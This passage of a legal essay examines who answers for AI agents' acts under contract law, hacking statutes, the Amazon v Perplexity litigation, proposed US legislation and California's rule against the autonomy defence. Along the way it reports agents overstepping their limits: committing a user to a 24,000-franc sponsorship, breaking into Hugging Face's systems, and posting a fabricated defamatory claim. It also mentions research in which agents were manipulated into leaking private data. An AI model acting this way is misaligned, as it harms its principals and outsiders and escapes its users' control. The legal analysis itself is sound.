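A false identity can also point to an innocent person. Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that people might rely too heavily on IDs and accuse someone who lacks the money or expertise to show that the system was wrong. They say an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

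Even a correct name doesn't prove fault or authority. A stranger may have manipulated Maria's agent, as researchers did to their own agents in *Agents of Chaos*, or the model may have invented the beetles despite sensible instructions. Flanagan similarly points out that knowing which software sent a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. A delegation token helps more because it records what the principal permitted. Maria's might read "buy oak, up to £2,000". Owen could check an order against that, but the spending limit wouldn't prevent a lie about Ruth, because posting one costs nothing.

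## When does a deal made by an agent bind its principal?

Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least some meetings there. While he slept, the agent wrote to people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao retells the story from a *New York Times* report of March 2026.

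If the organisers had sued Heyneman for the 24,000 francs, Swiss law might well have governed the contract, but the facts make a good test of the English and American rules. If the deal binds him, he owes the price of a sponsorship he never wanted. Otherwise, the organisers lose the sale, anything they spent in the meantime and any business they turned away.

A court could treat the software as a tool, so that its messages count as Heyneman's own. Or the court could apply the rules for human agents and ask whether the software had authority to bind him.

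### The software as a tool

People have long made contracts through machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held that a driver had made a contract with a car park through its automatic ticket machine. Solicitors Journal treats the case as an early foundation for the modern view that rights and duties belong to the people behind the technology. The commentary in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, similarly treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated.

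On this view, the software is a tool like a pen, so the question of whether it had authority doesn't arise. Contract law also judges agreement by how the other side could reasonably understand a message, whatever the sender privately wanted. Heyneman set the software to work and it accepted the sponsorship, so the acceptance is his and he owes the money.

He could still plead mistake, but that defence is narrow. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers offered hare skins at a price per pound when they meant the same price per piece, which made the skins far too cheap. The English court did not hold them to the deal because the buyer must have realised the mistake. American courts may also release a party when only he was mistaken, if the other side had reason to know or if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. But they refuse if he took the risk of a mistake, for example by going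 ahead despite knowing that he had only limited information. Someone who lets software negotiate for him while he sleeps seems to take much the same risk.

The tool rule is simple, and it puts the loss on the person who could have set a spending limit. Its weakness is that Heyneman's agent decided whom to approach, what to discuss and what to accept, whereas a ticket machine charges the price its owner chose. Calling the result "his own statement" amounts to deciding that he should bear the risk. That decision may be right, but the comparison with a pen is not enough to justify it.

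### Actual and apparent authority

Desai and Riedl warn that treating software as a legal person could lead to liability shields, but a court could apply the rules for human agents to software without making it a legal person. *You're Only Liable Twice*, a May 2025 law firm article in Technology's Legal Edge, suggests that English courts might apply those rules, but it treats the capacity in which an AI agent makes deals as an open question.

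The agent's actual authority covers what Heyneman expressly asked for and the ordinary steps needed to get it. A request to arrange a speaking slot plainly covers writing to organisers, and perhaps paying a small registration fee. Actual authority usually also depends on what the agent reasonably believed its principal wanted. It is doubtful that software believes anything, so a court would have to ask what a sensible human assistant would have understood, and such an assistant would have woken Heyneman to check.

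Yao agrees that a general request for access should not authorise a five-figure commitment, but reasons by comparing the agent to an independent contractor, who is hired for a result and chooses the methods. That comparison comes from the law on liability for a contractor's wrongs, and it is a poor guide to contracts. An auctioneer is usually an independent contractor, yet still binds the seller by accepting a bid. Heyneman's lack of control over the agent's methods therefore doesn't settle whether it could commit his money. His instruction matters more, and on actual authority alone the organisers probably could not enforce the sale.

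Apparent authority depends on Heyneman's own words and conduct towards the organisers. A human agent cannot create it by announcing "I am authorised to sign", and software should not be able to either. Heyneman told the businessman nothing, so the organisers would have to argue that he gave the agent the means to write in his name and sent it to negotiate with them. If that is enough, he owes the full price, even if he privately told the agent to spend nothing.

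The organisers' argument would be easier to make against a business that put a sales agent on its own website. The business has invited customers to deal with the software, so customers can reasonably assume it is authorised to quote ordinary prices. Technology's Legal Edge warns that apparent authority can be hard for principals to disprove.

### Approving the deal afterwards

A principal can also adopt an unauthorised deal after it is made. This is called ratification, and it binds the principal as if he had authorised the deal from the start. He must know the important facts and accept the whole deal or none of it. Heyneman, for example, couldn't have kept the benefits of the sponsorship and refused the fee.

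A principal can approve a deal through conduct. If Heyneman had gone to Davos and used a sponsor's pass, a court could have inferred that he approved. His actual conduct is more ambiguous. He said he couldn't pay, which is not quite a denial that he had agreed. But nearly 4,000 euros for attendance looks more like a new and smaller bargain than approval of the old one. If so, he owes nothing further and the organisers bear the rest of the loss.

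Some businesses accept such losses voluntarily. Desai and Riedl mention a company founder who honoured the wrong prices his or her AI software had quoted to customers. This protects customers well enough when the errors are small, but they cannot count on it for large ones.

### When the third party cannot sue the agent

Sometimes a human agent makes a deal in his own name without mentioning that he acts for someone else, whom the law calls an undisclosed principal. The third party can hold the agent to the contract. Once she discovers the principal, she can generally sue him too if the agent had actual authority.

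Suppose Heyneman's software had signed its messages "Alex Weber" and never mentioned Heyneman. A human Alex Weber would owe the 24,000 francs himself. Since no such person exists, the organisers could pursue only Heyneman. The sponsorship probably went beyond what he had authorised, in which case they would recover nothing from him under the ordinary rule.

In the English case *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893), the manager of a beerhouse bought cigars on credit although the owner had forbidden it. The seller thought the manager owned the business, but the court made the real owner pay. English lawyers have criticised the decision ever since, because the seller did not know about the owner and so had not relied on him. The Restatement of Agency still includes a similar rule. An AI agent that poses as a person creates much the same problem, and the rule might help the third party by putting the loss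 on whoever set the agent to work.

More often, a human agent names a principal but turns out to have no authority. The law then treats the agent as having promised that the authority existed. In *Collen v Wright* (1857), a land agent agreed to lease a farm on terms its owner had not authorised. The tenant recovered his loss from the agent's estate, even though the agent had believed he had authority.

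This implied promise protects third parties when the authority rules release the principal from a deal he did not authorise. The third party can claim the value of the lost bargain from the agent, unless the third party knew that the agent lacked authority. Software cannot promise anything and has no money. If a court applies the authority rules to AI agents, Heyneman is not bound and the organisers have nobody to sue, though they could have sued a human assistant who sent the same messages.

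A court could fill this gap by treating Heyneman as the one who made the promise. He would then owe the organisers roughly what the sponsorship was worth to them, which is close to holding him to the contract. The limits on his agent's authority would protect him very little. So it is hard to apply these rules to software in a way that is fair to both sides.

### The American statutes

Legislatures have settled that a contract can be formed without a human present. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. Every American state except New York has adopted this model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* enacts the rule almost word for word. Heyneman therefore could not avoid the deal merely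 because he was asleep.

Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person". The drafters' commentary counts the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own, because it regards the agent as a tool. In one example, a computer orders goods when stock figures meet conditions its owner has programmed. Heyneman set no comparable conditions. The drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent". A court would probably attribute the Davos acceptance to Heyneman, but under section 9 its legal effect depends on the circumstances and on other law.

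Section 10, which covers errors, protects people who deal with a machine better than people who use one to make deals. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering from a shop's software can cancel the order if the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She must report the mistake promptly, return or destroy what she received as the shop reasonably instructs, and not have benefited from what she received. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms.

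A person whose own software makes the error, which the commentary calls a system error, has no equivalent right. If the two sides had agreed on a security check that would have caught the error, and only one of them used it, that side can avoid the error's effect. Heyneman and the businessman had presumably agreed on no such check, so Heyneman would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, as in the hare skins case. He would bear the loss unless he could prove a mistake under that law.

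The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds little here because it has no rule of its own for unexpected output. Under the Act, a contract does not fail just because electronic agents helped to make it, so long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". To decide whether it is, a court must still apply the tool rule or the authority rules.

### The UN's model law

The UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, has written a more recent set of rules with AI in mind, the Model Law on Automated Contracting. The General Assembly recommended it to governments in December 2024, and UNCITRAL (2025) then published it with a guide for legislators. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another template, meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one.

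The Model Law expressly covers systems that do not always produce the same output from the same input. Article 7 tells a court whose action the output was:

1. If the parties to a contract agreed on a procedure for attribution, the court applies it.
2. Otherwise, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".
3. It may not refuse to do so solely because the outcome was unexpected.

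The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who stood to benefit, the nature of the contract and trade practice. Nearly all of these factors point to Heyneman. He need not have known about the individual steps. But the guide says that attribution only links the output to a person instead of the machine, and that other law decides what he owes. He could still bring a claim against whoever supplied the software.

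Article 8 covers unexpected automated actions, but countries may leave it out. Where a country enacts it, it applies unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The other side then cannot rely on an automated action if the person to whom the court attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it, and the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that he did not expect it. The article covers systems that worked as designed as well as programming errors and outside interference, so it could also help a principal when a stranger has manipulated the agent.

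Heyneman would need to meet both conditions to avoid paying. He can argue that nobody who asks for a speaking slot expects to buy a sponsorship. The organisers can reply that he let software negotiate unsupervised at an event where companies pay for attention. Even if he wins that argument, he still owes the money unless the businessman had reason to suspect that Heyneman knew nothing about the deal. If Heyneman establishes both points, the organisers cannot enforce the acceptance and must bear the loss.

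UNCITRAL's delegates disagreed about whether to include such an article. Some feared that it would interfere with national contract law, while others thought it would help countries whose existing law didn't resolve the question well. They compromised by making it optional, so the Davos dispute could be decided differently in two countries that had both adopted the Model Law.

### Whose knowledge counts?

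*Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020, is the leading case on mistakes in automated trading. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. When a failure in Quoine's systems cut off normal price data, B2C2's software sold ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

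Quoine argued that the traders on the other side had made an obvious mistake. No human at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the software. He had included the price of 10 bitcoin as a fallback for when market data ran short, and he had not been trying to exploit anyone's error. The majority therefore upheld the contracts and held Quoine liable for cancelling the trades.

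Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, dissented. In his view, the court should have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Mance would have let Quoine reverse them.

Solicitors Journal stresses that the case concerned deterministic software, which follows fixed rules. The majority's test makes sense for that kind of program, because someone chose the number 10 and a court can ask him why. But nobody chose the 24,000 francs in Heyneman's case, since the engineers who built his agent had never heard of the sponsorship and he had not thought of one when he typed his request.

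The test also gives an awkward result if the businessman used an agent too. Heyneman would have to prove that someone on the other side knew of his mistake, and there would be no such person. His plea of mistake would then fail, however absurd the price, because both sides had used agents. Mance's question would still work, since it depends on how the deal looks to a reasonable person who learns of it. It is better suited to agents that plan for themselves, but it gives less certainty to firms that trade at high speed and need to know that a completed trade will stand.

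UNCITRAL's delegates also considered a rule on state of mind. One suggestion was to infer it from a system's design and the circumstances in which someone put the system into operation, but UNCITRAL left the matter to judges.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

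The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. That is a claim for a wrong, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot had authority to change the fare rules. The decision is therefore narrower than commentators often suggest when they cite it as proof that a company must honour what its AI promises. The chatbot only answered a question on the airline's own website, unlike an agent that seeks out strangers and negotiates with them. A small-claims tribunal's decision also does not bind other courts.

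Solicitors Journal reviewed the law in 2026 and found no later case directly on point. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a claim proceed on the theory that Workday, which supplies AI screening software, had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The alleged agent was Workday itself, a company with assets and a legal identity, rather than its software. *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, still lists the treatment of an AI agent that exceeds its authority among the questions courts answer slowly, "if at all".

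### Was the organisers' reliance reasonable?

Under the tool rule, the authority rules and article 8, the outcome depends heavily on what the Davos organisers knew or should have known, but the rules differ on who must prove it. To establish apparent authority, the organisers must show that they reasonably believed Heyneman had approved. Under the tool rule or article 8, he is responsible unless he shows that they had reason to doubt it. When there is little evidence, the burden of proof could decide the case.

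The organisers have a reasonable argument that the deal binds Heyneman. Event organisers sell sponsorships all the time, a stranger who wants to get into Davos is a plausible buyer, and the organisers could not see Heyneman's instructions to the software. He could have set a spending limit or told the software to ask him before agreeing to anything, and he benefited from having it work while he slept. If businesses had to confirm every automated order with a human, automating orders would have little benefit.

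Heyneman's side can answer that the request was for a speaking slot, and that asking to speak is not an offer to pay. The sum was large for an individual, and the negotiation took a single night. Before reserving anything, the businessman could have sent one message asking Heyneman personally to confirm the price, or insisted on a signature. Software with access to a person's email can send messages for him, but that access doesn't prove he has let it spend his money.

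The answer should depend mainly on whether the businessman knew he was dealing with software. If the messages looked like Heyneman's own, he could reasonably take them at face value, and the organisers should not lose their sale because of a private misunderstanding between Heyneman and his software. If the businessman knew, his case is much weaker. By 2026 it was common knowledge that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions, and 24,000 francs was enough to justify one more email. Owen could still rely on an AI agent's order for £1,500 of oak at the usual price, since nothing about the order would give him reason to doubt it.

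A principal would therefore find it easier to escape a deal like this one if the agent identified itself as software. That gives people like Heyneman a selfish reason to choose agents that disclose what they are.

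## May an agent use a service whose owner has not agreed?

An agent that identifies itself as software is also easier for a website to block. Suppose Maria sends her agent to the timber market through her own account, although the market bans automated use. She can give the agent her password, but she doesn't own the market's computers. American courts have disagreed for about 25 years about whether a customer's permission can substitute for the owner's, and the answer currently depends on which legal claim the owner brings.

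### Trespass and hacking

Trespass to chattels is the tort of interfering with someone's movable property, such as a server. In *eBay v Bidder's Edge* (2000), Bidder's Edge, which compared prices across auction sites, used software that accessed eBay about 100,000 times a day. eBay blocked the company's internet addresses, but the company switched to others. The software made only about 1.5% of the requests eBay received, but a federal judge in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop because eBay's system could slow down or crash if other firms did the same.

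Three years later, California's Supreme Court made the claim much harder to win. In *Intel v Hamidi*, a former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. Intel lost because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor slowed them down, and the court did not count the hours its staff spent reading them. An agent that opens about as many pages as a human shopper would probably pass this test, though a large enough group of agents might not.

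Owners have therefore relied more on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal hacking law that is mainly criminal but also lets private parties sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the owner must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond its authorization, obtained information that way, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Intent is harder to prove when software breaks in without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Section 502 of California's Penal Code is similar but has no $5,000 threshold. It applies to anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and takes or uses data without permission.

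The CFAA does not define "authorization", so courts have had to decide whose permission counts. In *Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016), Power ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks, and its users let it into their Facebook accounts. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power got around the block. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that once Facebook had told Power to stop, Power needed Facebook's permission as well as the users'. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and walks into the bank with a shotgun. The bank can ban him even though his friend gave him permission to open the box.

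In *hiQ v LinkedIn*, hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs, and LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit decided in 2022 that hiQ had a serious argument that the CFAA did not apply, because anyone could read the profiles without a password. But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

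After these cases, lawyers could reasonably assume that the hacking laws protected whatever was behind a login, and that a customer's permission was no longer enough once the service's owner objected. A dispute over an AI shopping agent tested that assumption.

### Amazon v Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in Assistant. A user can ask the Assistant to find and buy something on Amazon through her own account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity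 released a new version of Comet within 24 hours to evade it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and section 502.

Amazon called this a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Amazon also said Comet made shopping worse and created privacy weaknesses. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* adds the complaint that Amazon has to filter out AI traffic before it charges advertisers.

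Perplexity answered that its users were the ones visiting Amazon. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address at checkout. Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* that Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to stifle competition and "bombard" shoppers with ads.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco relied on *Power Ventures* to grant Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of the store while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it could take effect on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 4 August it set the order aside.

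The appeal judges avoided the question of whose permission counted by asking who had accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, which means a person or a company. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion as describing the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Assistant ran in a browser on the user's machine, and on the evidence so far Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. Perplexity might receive screenshots and send the Assistant instructions, but the judges did not think that this alone amounted to accessing the servers. The user had accessed them, with Perplexity's help, so Amazon would probably lose under both statutes.

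The judges also worried that if Perplexity committed a crime by entering the store, a customer who asked it to buy toothpaste might be an accomplice. Courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, and the panel did so here. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

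Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, but on 10 September the court left it in place. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, the case is now back in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeal judges and alleges that server evidence contradicts what the judges heard. The August ruling depended on how the Assistant communicates with Amazon, so new evidence about this could matter a great deal. In the amended complaint, Amazon also relies on contract law rather than hacking law.

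### Does it matter where the agent runs?

The August ruling is narrower than "a tool, not a person" suggests. The judges said they were not creating a legal regime for agents. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, or whether a provider with enough control over its agent might count as entering a website itself. Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that agents increasingly run on their providers' computers. ChatGPT's agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer.

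If Maria's agent runs in her browser, she is the one who enters the timber market, but if an identical agent runs in its maker's data centre, the maker may be the one who enters. Maria might not know where her agent runs, and it makes little difference to the market.

Wu would instead ask whom the agent is acting for. Courts would presume that an agent carries its user's permission, and a service's owner could rebut this by showing that the agent's provider had used the visit for its own purposes. The proposal borrows from the rules on actual authority and from *Van Buren v United States* (2021), in which a police sergeant searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. This broke his department's policy, but the Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA because he was entitled to use the database. Wu argues that a shopper who is allowed into a store but uses forbidden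 software there is in much the same position.

This is a better test than location, but it has two weaknesses. Besides writing a policy, Amazon put up a barrier, which Perplexity allegedly got around. Wu replies that the barrier was only a rule about software "dressed in code", but acknowledges that the Supreme Court left open whether such barriers count.

The other problem is that an agent's access may not benefit anyone. If Maria's agent misread a page and began opening other buyers' invoices, its maker would gain nothing, so under Wu's test the access would count as Maria's. She has no right to see the invoices, but she did not mean to open them, so probably nobody would be liable under the CFAA.

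### Terms of use and technical blocks

A footnote in the August opinion preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. Such terms generally bind people who had fair notice of them and agreed, for instance by clicking a button when they opened an account. The market could close Maria's account or sue her for any loss her breach caused. It might also have a claim against the agent's maker for encouraging customers to break the terms. But one automated order for oak costs the market almost nothing, so it would have little loss to recover.

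Retailers have an obvious reason not to ban their own customers. Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of people who use forbidden agents, but Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had closed the account of anyone who used the Assistant.

Treating the Assistant as only a tool protects Perplexity but leaves its users more exposed, because the shopper is then the one who enters Amazon, just as Heyneman would be the one who accepted the sponsorship in Davos. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users. An ordinary shopper is probably safe, because the court in *Power Ventures* also held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. Someone who kept sending an agent after a personal warning would face more risk.

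Websites can also block agents. On 20 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin reports that Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship.

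The August ruling does not require a website to let an agent in, but where the agent runs on the user's machine, it makes it hard to use the CFAA against a maker that gets round a website's block. Website owners and agent makers may therefore settle many of these disputes by technical means, which favours the side with better engineers.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026 to give users a legal right to send an agent to large platforms. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), large platforms would have to admit authorised agents "on the same terms as a user", through an interface built for agents. The bill does not address agents that operate the user's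 own browser, as Comet's does.

The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft published in June, gives the details of the scheme at that stage. It covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. That would exclude a timber market, so Maria's agent would gain no right to enter it. On a platform large enough to qualify, an agent would have to meet several conditions:

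- Its provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law.
- The user must expressly authorise it and be able to withdraw that authority.
- It must protect the user's data, follow her directions, act with ordinary care and keep records that she can see.
- It may not hand its authority to another firm's agent unless the user specifically agrees and the other agent accepts the same duties.

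A platform could refuse an agent whose provider had not registered, or one that repeatedly helped with fraud or other malicious activity. It could also set reasonable security standards, but it would have to report any refusal based on them to the FTC, and the provider could appeal. The platform could charge a reasonable fee for heavy use.

The draft's protections against misuse are weak. Providers must take reasonable measures to make their agents comply, and the FTC could fine a provider or remove it from the register. But the draft attributes an agent's violations to its provider only when they form "a pattern or practice", and one serious mistake might not qualify. The agent must avoid foreseeable harm to its user but has no matching duty to outsiders. Users and platforms could complain to the FTC, but the draft does not give someone like Ruth that right. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that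 the bill as introduced also does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authorisation.

### How much control should owners have?

Owners have a good security argument. They pay for the servers, and customers will blame them when someone hijacks an account. *Agents of Chaos* showed that strangers can talk an agent into disclosing private information, and owners cannot take precautions against agents they mistake for people. Amazon says a shopping agent should respect a store's decision not to take part, as a delivery app should respect a restaurant's.

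Users also have a good argument for access. A shopper may want help comparing prices, and someone with poor eyesight may be unable to use a crowded page without software. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that a broad hacking law would also discourage journalists and researchers who collect information online.

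If a large platform can veto every outside agent, it can leave its customers with only the platform's own agent. Amazon's behaviour makes this worry more credible. Wu points out that Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature sends an agent to other retailers' websites to shop for Amazon's customers. Amazon also objects that outside agents bypass its personalised recommendations, which is a concern about sales rather than security.

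The security argument justifies requiring agents to identify themselves and excluding those that mishandle passwords, but not excluding a rival's agent that identifies itself and handles passwords safely. At present, though, identifying an agent puts its maker at a disadvantage, because the service is then more likely to block it. Perplexity refused to identify its Assistant and, so far, has kept its access.

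Warner's bill would improve that bargain on the largest platforms by offering access in return for registration. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* points out that the bill would also require those platforms to open a new access route before the technology to secure it is ready. There is much less reason to override the owner's refusal at a small site like the timber market, because its customers can easily go elsewhere.

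### Harms that access law does not cover

These laws mainly protect computer owners, and Ruth does not own the market's servers, so she has no claim in trespass. Section 502 gives a claim to the owner or lessee of the computer or the data. Anyone who suffers a loss can sue under the CFAA, but it defines loss mainly as the cost of investigating and repairing a computer and the costs of an interruption of service. Two cancelled orders for oak don't fit either category. The market could enforce its terms against Maria, but it doesn't have to do so for Ruth's sake.

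Permission also has little to do with whether an outsider suffers harm. The post about beetles would have been just as false if the market had allowed Maria's agent. Philadelphia's police put their tip form on a public web page, and MJ Rathbun published its attack on Shambaugh on its own blog, so neither agent had to break into anything.

Even a real intrusion may leave some victims without a remedy. Suppose an agent enters a customer's account without permission and copies private messages from the customer's friend. The friend has lost privacy but has no computer to repair, so she would struggle to show $5,000 of loss under the CFAA. Section 502 might help her if a court agreed that she owned the messages and had suffered a loss.

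## Can a company answer that the AI acted on its own?

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have told its agents to break into Hugging Face, so it is hard to prove the knowledge or intent that hacking laws require. A company in that position may answer that the AI acted on its own.

A company that says the AI acted on its own sometimes means that the AI did the act and the company did not. Air Canada came close to arguing this in *Moffatt*, where the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The argument is weak because the airline had put the chatbot on its own website and nobody can sue a chatbot. A stronger argument is that none of the company's people knew what the AI was about to do. Many civil wrongs and most serious crimes require knowledge or intent, and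 it is doubtful that software has either in a sense the law recognises.

### Wrongs that depend on a state of mind

Ruth's complaint about the beetle message runs into this problem. A false statement that damages someone's goods is called malicious falsehood in England and often trade libel in the United States. In California, she would have to prove that whoever made the statement knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. English law also requires malice. Maria never read the post, and the developer had never heard of Ruth. If a human assistant had posted the same lie on purpose, Ruth could have sued the assistant and probably his employer.

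Ruth would have a stronger case if the post had accused her of knowingly selling infested oak, because she could then sue for defamation over the harm to her own reputation. In England, she would not have to prove that anyone meant to harm her, but she would have to show serious harm to her reputation. In the United States, a private person usually has to prove at least negligence. It is hard to see why her chances should depend so heavily on whether the agent's false claim was about her or her wood.

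Fraud and deliberate interference with a contract also depend on what someone knew or intended. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for some AI harms, warns that no one could be liable when an AI system does something that would be unlawful if a person did it. A firm could then reduce its legal risk by replacing an employee with software that behaves no better.

Negligence does not require intent, but a defendant can still use the AI's independence to argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) warned California's lawmakers in *AB 316* that courts might struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blameworthiness to systems that behave unpredictably.

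### What California's statute removes

The committee was examining a bill by Assemblymember Maggy Krell that became section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code on 1 January 2026. The section applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, such a defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce its output. In a California case, the section would therefore apply to Maria as well as to the companies that built her agent.

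Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants keep every other defence and may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316*, an analysis prepared for the state Senate, amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available under the bill.

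The section does not create a new claim or name the person who must pay. If Ruth sued Maria for negligence in California, she would still have to prove four things:

1. Maria owed her a duty of care that covered this kind of financial loss.
2. Maria failed to take reasonable care, for example by letting the agent post messages that nobody checked.
3. That failure caused the false post and the cancelled orders.
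4. Ruth lost money as a result.

Maria could not avoid liability by saying that her agent acted on its own. But she could argue that no reasonable person would expect a purchasing agent to invent a beetle infestation, or that the software maker's hidden instructions were to blame.

The argument that section 1714.46 forbids is hard to separate from the evidence it allows. A developer may not argue that the agent acted autonomously, but can call an expert to testify that nobody could have predicted the agent's behaviour. The section probably matters most when a defendant compares the AI to an independent person. Courts sometimes excuse a careless defendant because someone else's unforeseeable act was the immediate cause of the harm, and the section prevents a company from using this defence by treating its own software as that other person.

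The section also does not clearly solve the problem of intent. A plaintiff suing under a law that requires a knowing act could argue that "no human here knew" is the autonomy defence in other words. The company would reply that the plaintiff must prove knowledge, so denying it isn't a defence. The company's reading seems better. If the legislature had wanted to remove the knowledge requirement from laws such as section 502, which is also a criminal statute, it would probably have done so openly.

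### LASST v OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that LASST sued because Hugging Face, the "obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

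LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 by accessing Hugging Face's computers or causing others to access them, by taking or using data, and by introducing malicious code. It relies on section 1714.46 to block the argument that only the agents did these things. LASST cannot sue directly under section 502 because it neither owns nor leases the computers or data. It sued instead under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice because it violates another law. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST also calls it unfair for OpenAI to make other people bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions.

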